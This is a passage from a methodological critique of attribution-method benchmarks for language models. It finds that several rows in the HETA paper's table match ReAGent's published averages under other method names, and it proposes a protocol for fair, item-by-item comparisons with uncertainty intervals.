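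Some Soft-NC values in the HETA paper are negative, such as −1.48 for attention rollout on Llama. Soft-NC is a ratio of two distances, so it can't be negative, but its logarithm, which Zhao and Shan report, can be. The main text of the HETA paper doesn't mention logarithms, but the negative values make sense only if the table uses a logarithmic or similar scale.

The claim that HETA beats the next best method on GPT-J "by over 2×" has no clear meaning on a logarithmic scale, because a gap between two logarithms is a difference, not a ratio. HETA's score of 10.3 is also hard to believe on this scale. If the logarithms are natural, HETA's Soft-NC was nearly 30,000 times the Soft-NC for random scores. The Hellinger distance can't exceed 1, so on at least some prompts, masking with random scores would have had to move the model's prediction by no more than about 0.00003. That would be strange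 if the random scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, because they would blank out about half of the prompt.

The figure for Integrated Gradients on GPT-J, 1.87, is also the six-model average in the ReAGent paper. Four more rows in the HETA table match those averages, but under the names of different methods. These are the LongRA values:

| Row in the HETA paper, GPT-J | Soft-NC | Soft-NS | Row in the ReAGent paper, six models | Soft-NC | Soft-NS |
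|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.87 | 0.45 | Integrated Gradients | 1.865 | 0.451 |
| ContextCite | 1.42 | 0.03 | Input × gradient | 1.423 | 0.030 |
| TDD | 1.10 | −0.12 | Gradient SHAP | 1.101 | −0.116 |
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | −0.01 | LIME | 0.412 | −0.012 |
| fAML | 0.21 | −0.10 | Attention rollout | 0.209 | −0.099 |

The five rows also match on TellMeWhy and WikiBio, so 30 values in total agree to within rounding. In the Llama-3.1-70B part of the table, the LongRA values for the same five methods match Zhao and Shan's averages for OPT-6.7B, again mostly under different method names. For example, the −1.48 listed for attention rollout on all three datasets is LIME's average on OPT-6.7B.

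Chance can't reasonably explain so many matches. Neither the numbers nor the main text of the HETA paper shows how they came about, though a mix-up in assembling the table would be enough to cause them. Until someone reruns these methods, the five rows are not evidence of how well ContextCite, TDD or the others perform on GPT-J or Llama, and HETA's lead over them is unconfirmed. ReAGent's row does not match the earlier paper, which reported a GPT-J score more than three times as high, so that comparison also needs a new run.

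### A protocol for comparing methods

The following steps would prevent most of these problems:

1. Use the same items for every method. When comparing models, use the items that all of them answer correctly, and report how many each model lost.
2. Ask the same attribution question. Fix the response, the model score, the eligible tokens and the text held constant, and treat the pieces of a word as one unit.
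3. Give every method the same amount of text to keep or remove, either with a fixed number of tokens or with Huang and Chan's correction for soft masking.
4. Choose each method's settings on separate examples, and publish the results for the other settings too. If a method involves randomness, repeat it and report the spread.
5. Report each model and task separately, since an average over six models would have hidden LIME's failure on OPT. Normalize by the attainable limits before comparing models.
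6. Include random scores, a recency baseline and, for questions about a passage, word overlap. Print the original scores next to the random one, so that readers can check any ratio or logarithm. A Soft-NS of 0 has no logarithm, so a paper that uses that scale also has to say how it treated such items.
7. Give an uncertainty interval for the difference between two methods, calculated item by item.

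Comparing two methods item by item is more precise than comparing their averages, because some items are harder than others for every method. Suppose two methods average 0.42 and 0.40 on 100 items, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20. The 95% confidence intervals for the two averages are about 0.38 to 0.46 and 0.36 to 0.44, which overlap. But if the differences on individual items have a standard deviation of 0.05, the interval for the average difference is about 0.01 to 0.03, and the first method's lead is probably real.

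LongRA's prompts come from only 15 templates. Prompts from the same template resemble each other, so a tester should treat them as a group when calculating the interval. Likewise, running seven prompts on six models, as Shilpika and colleagues did, doesn't produce 42 independent items. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would win on at least six of seven prompts about 12% of the time.

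Zhao and Shan tested whether each method differed significantly from random scores, which doesn't show whether ReAGent differs from Integrated Gradients. Their table contains 288 such tests at the 5% level, so about 14 would look significant even if no method differed from random.

Finally, someone other than a method's authors should run the comparison. HETA, ReAGent and LTP each did best overall in the paper that introduced it. Huang and Chan reported a less favourable result for ReAGent, but they were promoting their own method and used different datasets and a corrected measure, so their result doesn't refute the original one. An outside tester could start by reproducing one published score for each method with its authors' code, and move on to new models only once those scores match.
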